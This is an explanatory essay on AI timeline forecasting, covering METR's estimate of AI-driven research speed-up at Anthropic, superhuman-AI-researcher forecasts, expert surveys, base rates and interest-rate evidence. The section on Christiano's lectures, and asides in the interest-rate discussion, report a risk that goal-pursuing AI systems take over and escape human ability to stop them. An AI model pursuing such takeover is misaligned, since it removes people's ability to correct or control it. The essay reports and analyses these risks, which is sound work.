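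Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Roughly, progress is now 1.9 times its old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. (The 1.7 in the Haiku document is instead an estimate of the acceleration from all causes.) By Cotra's method, without allowing for used-up ideas, a speed-up of 1.7 requires four to six times as much research labour. Applying the same 80% to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers gives an AI speed-up of only 1.3, which requires two to three times as much.

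The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

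In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, believes Anthropic has already met it.

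### What workers and companies report

In informal polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure they had given a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. Cotra notes that the 12-fold estimate closely matches the tenfold increase in research labour that she calculated by a different method.

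Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

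Repeating that trial would be the obvious way to check the new estimates, but METR can no longer do it reliably. Developers now depend on AI so much that they refuse to work without it, which makes it hard to form a control group (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). They also work differently now, so timing individual tasks is less meaningful than it was.

Companies can count output instead. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In September the company published ratings of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The share that Claude led, with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. These ratings are closer to what forecasters need,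 but Anthropic used its own models to produce them, and they measure Claude's share of tasks rather than its share of the research's value.

### From 1.7 to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

Lifland and colleagues had not expected a speed-up of 1.7 so soon. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who made their most aggressive forecast, gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They calculate that this speed-up puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used six methods to estimate when SAR will arrive.

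| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported gains | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation ratings | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR | February 2027 |

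The first method uses research taste, the skill AI needs to get from AC to SAR. It assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace and that automation adds no further acceleration. It gives a date of July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. This is perhaps the most informative of the six because it requires only that the faster pace continue.

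Extending the self-reported gains exponentially gives the latest date. The forecasters think an exponential may be too cautious, but the self-reports may be too high. Extending the automation ratings gives late 2027, again assuming no further acceleration from automation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the same ratings as pointing to nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

The fourth method estimates how much each extra point on the capability index adds to AI's usefulness in research. The speed-up grew so large so quickly that recent points must have multiplied it by more than earlier ones did, and the forecasters extend that increase in a straight line. If the self-reported gains are right, the date is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all the growth happened within twelve months, so the line is steeper and the date is July.

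Tom Davidson's feedback model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. SAR would come before that. The model assumes that software improvements are enough, so its results are not evidence that they are.

For the last estimate, the forecasters ran their existing simulation and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The date is so early because, in the typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September, and automation then sped up progress further. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, SAR came later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs they had first kept.

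A problem with selecting runs in this way is that it treats 1.7 as a known fact, although METR would not be surprised if the acceleration from all causes were only 1.3. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's August forecast starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7. If METR's findings are ten times as likely when the speed-up is that large as when it is smaller, the chance should rise to only 29%. The forecasters' reply is that a surprise of this size suggests the model was wrong and the 4% was too low to begin with. They list several possible errors in the model but could not reach strong conclusions about which ones mattered.

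The agreement between the methods is also less convincing than it looks, because they all depend on one company and two of them use the self-reports that METR considers very weak. But the first three leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates are too late if that acceleration happens.

### How the forecasters' dates have moved

The AI Futures forecasters have changed their minds in both directions since they published *AI 2027*, and the milestones have changed too.

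| Forecast made | By | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* (a scenario, not a median) | superhuman coder, similar to AC | March 2027 |
| End of 2025 | Lifland | AC | median mid-2032 |
| Early 2026 | Lifland | AC | median mid-2030 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | the team | AC | medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | median end of 2028 |
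| November 2026 | the team | SAR | probably during 2027 |
| November 2026 | the team | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The move between August and November is larger than it looks in the table, because SAR is harder to reach than AC. If Lifland now expects SAR in 2027, he must also expect AC by then, which is at least four and a half years earlier than he expected it at the end of 2025. At that time he gave AC only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

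METR's report was surprising, so it was reasonable for the team to change its dates. But the report was the largest single influence on the new dates, and its most important evidence is secret. If Anthropic's own analysis puts AI's contribution nearer 1.3, the team would have good reason to move its dates back a long way.

How much the report should change someone's forecast also depends on what they already believed. Mowshowitz changed his only slightly, because he had already taken the companies' public statements as a sign that progress was speeding up. Six weeks earlier, a document for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, however, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, so someone can find the report unsurprising without accepting the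 team's conclusion.

### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano gave a similarly short timeline in three public lectures in November 2026. The published summary says AI capabilities will probably start improving much faster within the next year or two, as AI automates AI research. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique used to train ChatGPT, and led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

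Christiano is mainly concerned with what happens after that. He sees a high risk that within three years, AI systems pursuing their own goals will take over and people will no longer be able to stop them. He thinks most of this risk is more than a year away, but that the risk in the next six to twelve months is also meaningful. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the actual chance is much lower because the world will be more careful.

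Christiano stresses that these numbers are his opinion and do not come from a quantitative model or a record of similar events. His forecast is therefore the view of an expert who has seen much of the same public evidence, rather than a seventh method alongside the six above. It also concerns a different event, since a takeover requires AI systems to have the goal of taking control as well as the ability.

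### Whether the speed-up will continue

METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in.

While AI is still taking over more of the research work, progress speeds up whether the returns ratio is above or below 1. METR's measurements come from such a period, so a doubling of the pace doesn't show that AI research has become self-sustaining.

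SAR could arrive in 2027 even if the ratio is below 1, because the remaining automation might be enough to reach it. Forecasts for later, more powerful systems depend much more on the ratio, as does Cotra's warning that a compounding speed-up would lead to superintelligence within a year.

Ramez Naam claims that index scores are rising faster than usefulness in real research. This raises a separate doubt about METR's 1.9, which comes from the same kind of index. If he is right, some of the measured acceleration may be only improvement on tests. But his data come from Google and OpenAI, so they don't show whether Anthropic's researchers are getting more done.

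Revenue is another way to check for acceleration, and it depends on what customers will pay for rather than on test scores. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. But the combined growth rate can rise without any company growing faster, if the fastest-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic's share was rising. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic starts the year with a fifth of it and 6.8-fold when it starts with half.

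Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its tenfold growth once it earned most of the revenue. A slowdown would be some, but not strong, evidence against a large gain in useful capability, because sales also depend on prices, competition and the supply of chips. The unreleased models behind METR's estimate had not yet brought in any revenue.

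## Using expert surveys, forecasting panels, base rates and interest rates

A forecaster can also estimate an arrival date without a model of how AI improves, by asking experts or forecasting panels, looking at how often comparable projects have succeeded, or inferring investors' expectations from bond prices. These methods are crude, but they don't depend on the returns ratio or on the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, so they offer some check on the forecasts that do.

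### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered questions in October 2023. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which the group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

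| Survey | Respondents | Median date, every task | Median date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gives three points on a distribution. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each respondent's points and averages the curves, so the medians in the table are the dates at which the average curve reaches 50%.

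The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations in 2023 probably arises because respondents think about particular jobs before they give a date for all occupations. They consider jobs such as surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case is likely to give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Forecasts also tend to be later when respondents give the chance by a stated year than when they name the year by which they see a 50% chance.

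Changing the wording of a survey question can shift the median forecast by decades because respondents' probabilities rise so slowly over time. If a researcher puts the chance of arrival at 50% by 2047 and 60% by 2077, a wording that lowers each estimate by ten percentage points moves the median from 2047 to 2077.

Surveys also go out of date quickly. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that by the following autumn, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task had moved 13 years closer. Publication delays add to the problem. On 30 July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to a forum question by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". By then the newest published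 answers in the series were 21 months old.

Publication dates can mislead by much more than that. Müller and Bostrom (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–50. The paper appeared online in August 2025, but they surveyed the experts in 2012 and 2013.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) avoids some of these delays by surveying the same people every month. Its panel includes experts (AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers), members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half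 from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median alone doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as the human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year in which the panel would reach that agreement.

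The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and a median year of 2050 if it arrives at all. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Assuming AGI arrives, the experts' forecast puts the chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast and multiply by 80%, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it passes 50% in about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

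FRI's forecast for AGI is later than the AI Futures forecast, which gives a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. Most of the gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, though assumptions about a deliberate slowdown may account for part of it. Definitions can't explain it, because FRI's AGI has to beat a good professional while TED-AI has to match the top experts, which if anything makes TED-AI the harder milestone.

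The panel's forecasts in the same survey can be checked against later results. When the survey opened, METR's best measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly half the pace METR had recently measured. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of more than three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, which implies at least a year and a half per doubling. The best models may already have passed eight hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a quarter of the 50% horizon, the 50% horizon of a working week reported in November 2026 corresponds to an 80% horizon of about ten hours.

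This is a good reason to think the panel's AGI dates are too late as well, but it doesn't show by how much. A panelist could underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right that machines will take decades to outperform good professionals in every occupation.

The panel's views have also changed slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their expectation of AI's importance in 2040 by only 0.20 points on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The top level of that scale, for technologies comparable to the rise of humans, is the closest thing in the survey to a singularity, and experts gave it an 11% chance by 2040.

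FRI asks what the panel will agree on because nobody else has the job of declaring that AGI exists. Answers to this kind of question are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, panelists predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described the years to 2030. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of colleagues to call it rapid, so that 20% is not a probability of rapid progress. FRI revised its report after critics pointed out this error, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question is less likely to be misread this way because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, though the majority could be slow to agree.

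### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines, giving more weight to recent ones. On 26 July 2026 it listed a median forecast of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900.

Both questions define their milestone by a list of tests. A weakly general system has to pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of an American university entrance exam and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The general system has to pass a harder Turing test, score highly on a wide range of exam and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car. A single system must pass every test on its list, so the arrival date depends on whichever test takes longest, or on when somebody tries them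 all. Neither date is a direct estimate of when AI will be able to do AI research.

*Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* objects that writers often list Metaculus's dates for AGI alongside surveys of researchers, even though its forecasters need no expertise. Metaculus scores forecasters on settled questions and they learn from their mistakes, so the lack of an expertise requirement doesn't make them worse at forecasting. But no question about the date of AGI has been settled yet, so a good record on other questions is only indirect evidence that they can predict it.

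### The record of past predictions

Modern surveys are too recent to show whether people can predict AI decades ahead. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) instead looked at predictions individuals had published since 1950. Of the 257 predictions they started with, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the date by which the predictor thought human-level AI was 50% likely if there was one. The database also records the basis for each prediction, such as a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or somebody's authority.

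The predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and seven dates fell after 2100. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 predictions. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed without human-level AI, and about the same range was also the most common among these failed predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala's further conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs, rests on a spreadsheet mistake, though people still repeat it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", so an AI researcher who gave an argument went into the non-expert group, and a journalist who quoted a researcher could count as an expert.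 Five people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

| Predictor | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
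|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they differ, with AGI researchers giving the earliest dates. This is unsurprising, because people who think a goal is far off are less likely to spend their careers on it. The table can't show which group is more accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future.

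Published predictions may also be unrepresentative. Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count the whole survey as one prediction, the same as one enthusiast's predicted date.

According to the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that a technology will arrive just in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds onto computers. Their predicted dates were generally close to their own seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, later based the law on her anecdote and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau.

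Armstrong and Sotala tested a strong version of this law, which says that the predicted date falls at the end of the predictor's life. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate life expectancy, only 12 (22%) had a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after expected death, about 17% would fall in that window, so the data give the strong version little support.

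The weaker claim is that people predict arrival at some point within their own lifetimes. It remains untested, because Armstrong and Sotala don't report how many of the 55 did so. Even a high number wouldn't be evidence of wishful thinking, because a 40-year-old who expects AI in twenty years, for any reason, is predicting it within a normal lifetime. A better test would compare older and younger people who made predictions in the same year, to see whether the older ones gave earlier dates.

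### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A forecaster who distrusts both surveys and trends might estimate the chance of AGI using only how long people have been trying to build it. Tom Davidson developed this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

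The method treats each year of research as a trial that might succeed. Nobody knows the chance of success per trial, and every failure is evidence that it is low. Suppose the chance in the first year is $1/N$. Davidson's version of a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace sets the chance in the next year, after $n$ failures, at

$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

To find the chance that the next $m$ years all fail, we multiply the yearly chances of failure together. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

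$$P(\text{arrival within } m \text{ years}) = 1-\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}$$

AI became a research field in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had tried for 70 years without building AGI. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, the chance of AGI within the next ten years is $1 - 369/379$, or about 2.6%.

Davidson chose 1/300 by looking at several reference classes, including technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. None of these closely resembles AGI. He considered values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

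The definition of a trial is also a choice. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a year of research today is a more serious attempt. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial. If total effort doubles over the next ten years, that counts as 70 trials, compared with ten if each year is one trial. A thousandfold increase since the field began would count as 694 failed trials. The last two rows of the table use these growth figures, which are invented, and assume that effort has grown tenfold since 2012.

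| Type of trial | First trial succeeds | Failures counted since | Chance in next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1/1,000 | 1956 | 0.9% |
| One year | 1/300 | 1956 | 2.6% |
| One year | 1/300 | 2012 | 3.1% |
| One year | 1/100 | 1956 | 5.6% |
| One year | 1/100 | 2012 | 8.1% |
| 1% more effort | 1/300 | 1956 | 6.6% |
| 1% more effort | 1/300 | 2012 | 11.7% |

A forecaster might start counting trials in 2012 because that is when deep learning, the method behind today's AI, began to outperform its rivals, and the decades of work on other methods may be weak evidence about its chances. With yearly trials and a first-year chance of 1/300, the later start makes little difference because it removes only 56 failures, a small number compared with 300. It matters more if the initial chance is higher or if trials are measured by effort. Davidson also considered counting each 1% increase in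 the computing power used to train the largest AI system as a trial. If that power grows fourfold a year, each year contains 139 trials. After weighing the different versions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%.

The method leaves out what AI research has achieved, so it would give the same answer in 2026 whether the best AI systems could do a week's programming or could barely add. Each failure also lowers the hazard rate, which has the odd result that, with yearly trials and a first-year chance of 1/300, the median arrival date is 369 years away. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence. It is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the burden of proof justifies giving AGI within ten years a one-in-a-million chance, since even the most sceptical row of the table gives almost 1%.

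### What real interest rates imply

Financial markets offer another outside check, because investors who misjudge the future lose money. At the start of 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher than they were. People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer, and no reason if they expect to be dead. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher interest.

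Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule,

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, $\sigma$ measures how much people want to keep their consumption even over time, and $\rho$ is how heavily they discount the future, including the risk that they won't be alive. With $\sigma$ at 1 and $\rho$ at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

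Nobody is certain of such growth, so the chance of it has to enter the calculation. Consider a bond that pays out in thirty years. If humanity is extinct by then, the payment is worthless. If the economy has been growing by 30% a year for two decades, people are about 190 times as rich and hardly care about the money. The bond is valuable only if neither has happened, so its price falls roughly in proportion to the survival probability $S$. Over $T$ years, this adds about

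$$\frac{-\ln S}{T}$$

to the yearly interest rate. If $S$ is 50% after thirty years, the addition is 2.3 percentage points. With a constant hazard rate, the addition is close to the hazard rate itself, so a forecaster who sees a 7% chance of arrival each year should expect real interest rates about seven points above normal.

Chow and colleagues used a fuller model and got similar results. The chances in the table are as seen from the end of 2022.

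| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |

Interest rates depend little on whether investors expect AI to enrich people or kill them. In the third row, moving from certainty of a good outcome to certainty of extinction raises the rate by only half a percentage point. Interest rates are therefore a better guide to arrival dates than share prices, which growth might raise but extinction would lower. For the same reason, we can't infer from interest rates which outcome investors expect.

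The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Halperin put it at 2.75% in an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in at least twenty years but within the historical range. If expectations of AI explained the whole 1.15-point rise, the formula above would imply a hazard of a little over 1% a year and a 29% chance of arrival within thirty years. Halperin thinks monetary policy and the fight against inflation are more likely causes. In his view, investors do not expect 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty, but interest rates are too imprecise a measure to rule out a milder boom with 5% growth.

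AI also affects interest rates in ways that have nothing to do with a singularity. Horwich (2026) writes in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that investment in data centres pushes rates up, although a fall in housing investment offsets this for now. A future rise in real rates would therefore not clearly show that investors expect a singularity. A low rate is better evidence that they don't expect one soon, because that expectation would add many percentage points to the rate, and something else would have to cancel them out.

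### Objections to the interest-rate argument

The argument depends on growth making an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument, allows for some such exceptions. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar could remain valuable however rich they become. People who care only about being richer than their neighbours would gain nothing from growth that enriches everyone equally. In both cases, the prospect of a boom need not raise interest rates, although the prospect of extinction still would. Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower rates, because people save more as a precaution.

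People might also save more if they expect their wealth to determine how much AI labour they control after the transition. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models this competition for wealth and finds that interest rates still rise before transformative AI arrives.

There is reasonable evidence that real interest rates are linked to growth. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada have tended to precede faster growth, though the data cover only a few decades and nothing close to 30% growth. The evidence that extinction risk would also affect rates is indirect. People in Malawi saved more and invested more in education when a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to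 finish college. These people were responding to their own risk of death, not to a risk that everyone dies at once.

Direct tests of how bonds react to AI news have given puzzling results. Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average across 15 release events for major AI models in 2023 and 2024. In their model, each release either lowered the growth that investors expected or cut the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.13 points. A fall in that chance seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. Fifteen such cuts add up to about two points, so investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2% a year, when the real rate was only 1.6%.

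*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found the opposite pattern for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by about 0.10 points around the median release, and with these models included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Bond traders may be reacting to AI news, but these studies don't show when they expect a singularity.

Market prices may also reflect the views of people who have never seriously considered a singularity. Interest rates roughly average investors' expectations, weighted by wealth. If the holders of 5% of all wealth saw a 50% chance of a singularity within five years and everyone else saw none, rates would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among other influences.

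Chow and colleagues answer that if the market is wrong, the few investors who know better can make a fortune, and their trades will correct the price. They could bet against long-term government bonds, for example, because a bond fund with an average duration of 20 years would lose about 60% of its value if real rates rose by three percentage points. Market prices have also quickly reflected some surprising facts. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices alone that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium.

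But this bet pays only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If a hostile AI takes over without warning, investors won't be able to collect. If AI brings abundance, they will profit when they least need the money. And if rates fall before they rise, someone who borrowed to place the bet may have to sell at a loss. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the risks of early losses and sudden extinction, though they think sudden extinction requires a very fast takeover that investors don't see coming.

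The lithium example is also weaker than it looks, because some people already knew the answer and investors could expect to learn it fairly soon. Chow and colleagues say that tests of how well markets forecast over longer periods are still needed. Low real rates are good evidence that the investors who hold most of the money are not preparing for a singularity within ten years, but weaker evidence that they have good reason not to.

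## Combining the evidence into one probability distribution

The forecasts described so far concern different events, make different assumptions about government policy, and often rely on the same data. To combine them, a forecaster has to choose one milestone, convert each forecast to it, adjust for the forecast's assumptions, and decide how much weight to give it. The result should give the chance of reaching the milestone by each of several dates, and leave some probability for "much later or never".

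### Converting to one milestone

The milestone should be close to what the decision depends on, even if that makes it harder to check. In the forum discussion of his essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord defends a rather vague milestone, roughly AI that could take over the world or double the pace of technological progress. A more precise definition, such as AI that can replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, makes the date depend on the last 1% of those jobs, where companies might keep people for legal reasons unrelated to danger.

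To convert a forecast, we need to estimate the gap between the two milestones. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives 2034 as his median date for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the probability that people lose any plausible chance of stopping a hostile AI less than 3 years after that AI arrives at 25%, less than 10 years after at 50%, and less than 50 years after at 75%.

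Adding the two medians gives 2044, but that is probably too early. Suppose, in round numbers, that the first milestone is equally likely to be 2, 8 or 25 years away, and the gap is equally likely to be 2, 10 or 60 years. If the two delays are unrelated, the nine possible totals are equally likely and their median is 27 years, compared with 18 from adding the medians. If a shorter wait for the first milestone always comes with a shorter gap, because fast progress causes both, the median total is 18. The conversion therefore depends on both the lengths of the two delays and how closely they are related.

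### Allowing for a slowdown

Most of the recent forecasts are conditional, which means that they give the chance of arrival only if some assumption holds. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A planner who isn't sure of that has to add the two cases together:

$$P(\text{arrival}) = P(\text{no slowdown})\,P(\text{arrival}\mid\text{no slowdown}) + P(\text{slowdown})\,P(\text{arrival}\mid\text{slowdown})$$

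If the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall chance of SAR by then is 47.5%. SAR is therefore probable if there is no slowdown, as the forecasters assume, but slightly less likely than not overall.

If governments are most likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fastest, a year without a slowdown would suggest that progress had been less alarming. But forecasters who assume no slowdown are usually estimating the chance of arrival if AI developed at full speed and nobody interfered. The planner should use such an estimate only if the chance of a slowdown doesn't depend much on how fast AI is improving.

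### Choosing weights

In the early 2020s, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to weight five models of when transformative AI would arrive by how much they trusted each. Averaging the models using the staff's mean weights gave a 27% chance by 2050. One person, whose weights gave a chance of about 41%, put 83% of the weight on Cotra's biological anchors. Another, whose weights gave about 16%, put 14% on it. These forecasts are now only of historical interest, but the exercise shows how much a combined forecast can depend on how the forecaster weights the models.

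Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should give nearly all the weight to their own view. When equally well-informed people disagree, some must see the matter more clearly than others, but it would be odd for anyone to be sure that they are in the clearer-sighted group. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI but could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He added that broad uncertainty does not entitle people to pick whichever date suits them.

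### Forecasts that share evidence

Several forecasts that agree are better evidence than one only if they add information. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out what the combined probability should be in different situations. Suppose two people start from 50%, see independent evidence, and each arrive at 80%. Multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives combined odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But if they saw the same evidence, the combined probability is still 80%.

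The mistake grows quickly with the number of forecasts. If six people read the same report and each put the chance of SAR in 2027 at 70%, multiplying their odds as though the forecasts were independent would give a probability of over 99%.

The November forecasts share a lot of evidence. The AI Futures dates and Cotra's conclusions both rely heavily on METR's report on Anthropic. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, though he prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, so his forecast isn't independent either. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* tries to avoid such cascades of deference by stating probabilities close to what they would be without deferring to anyone.

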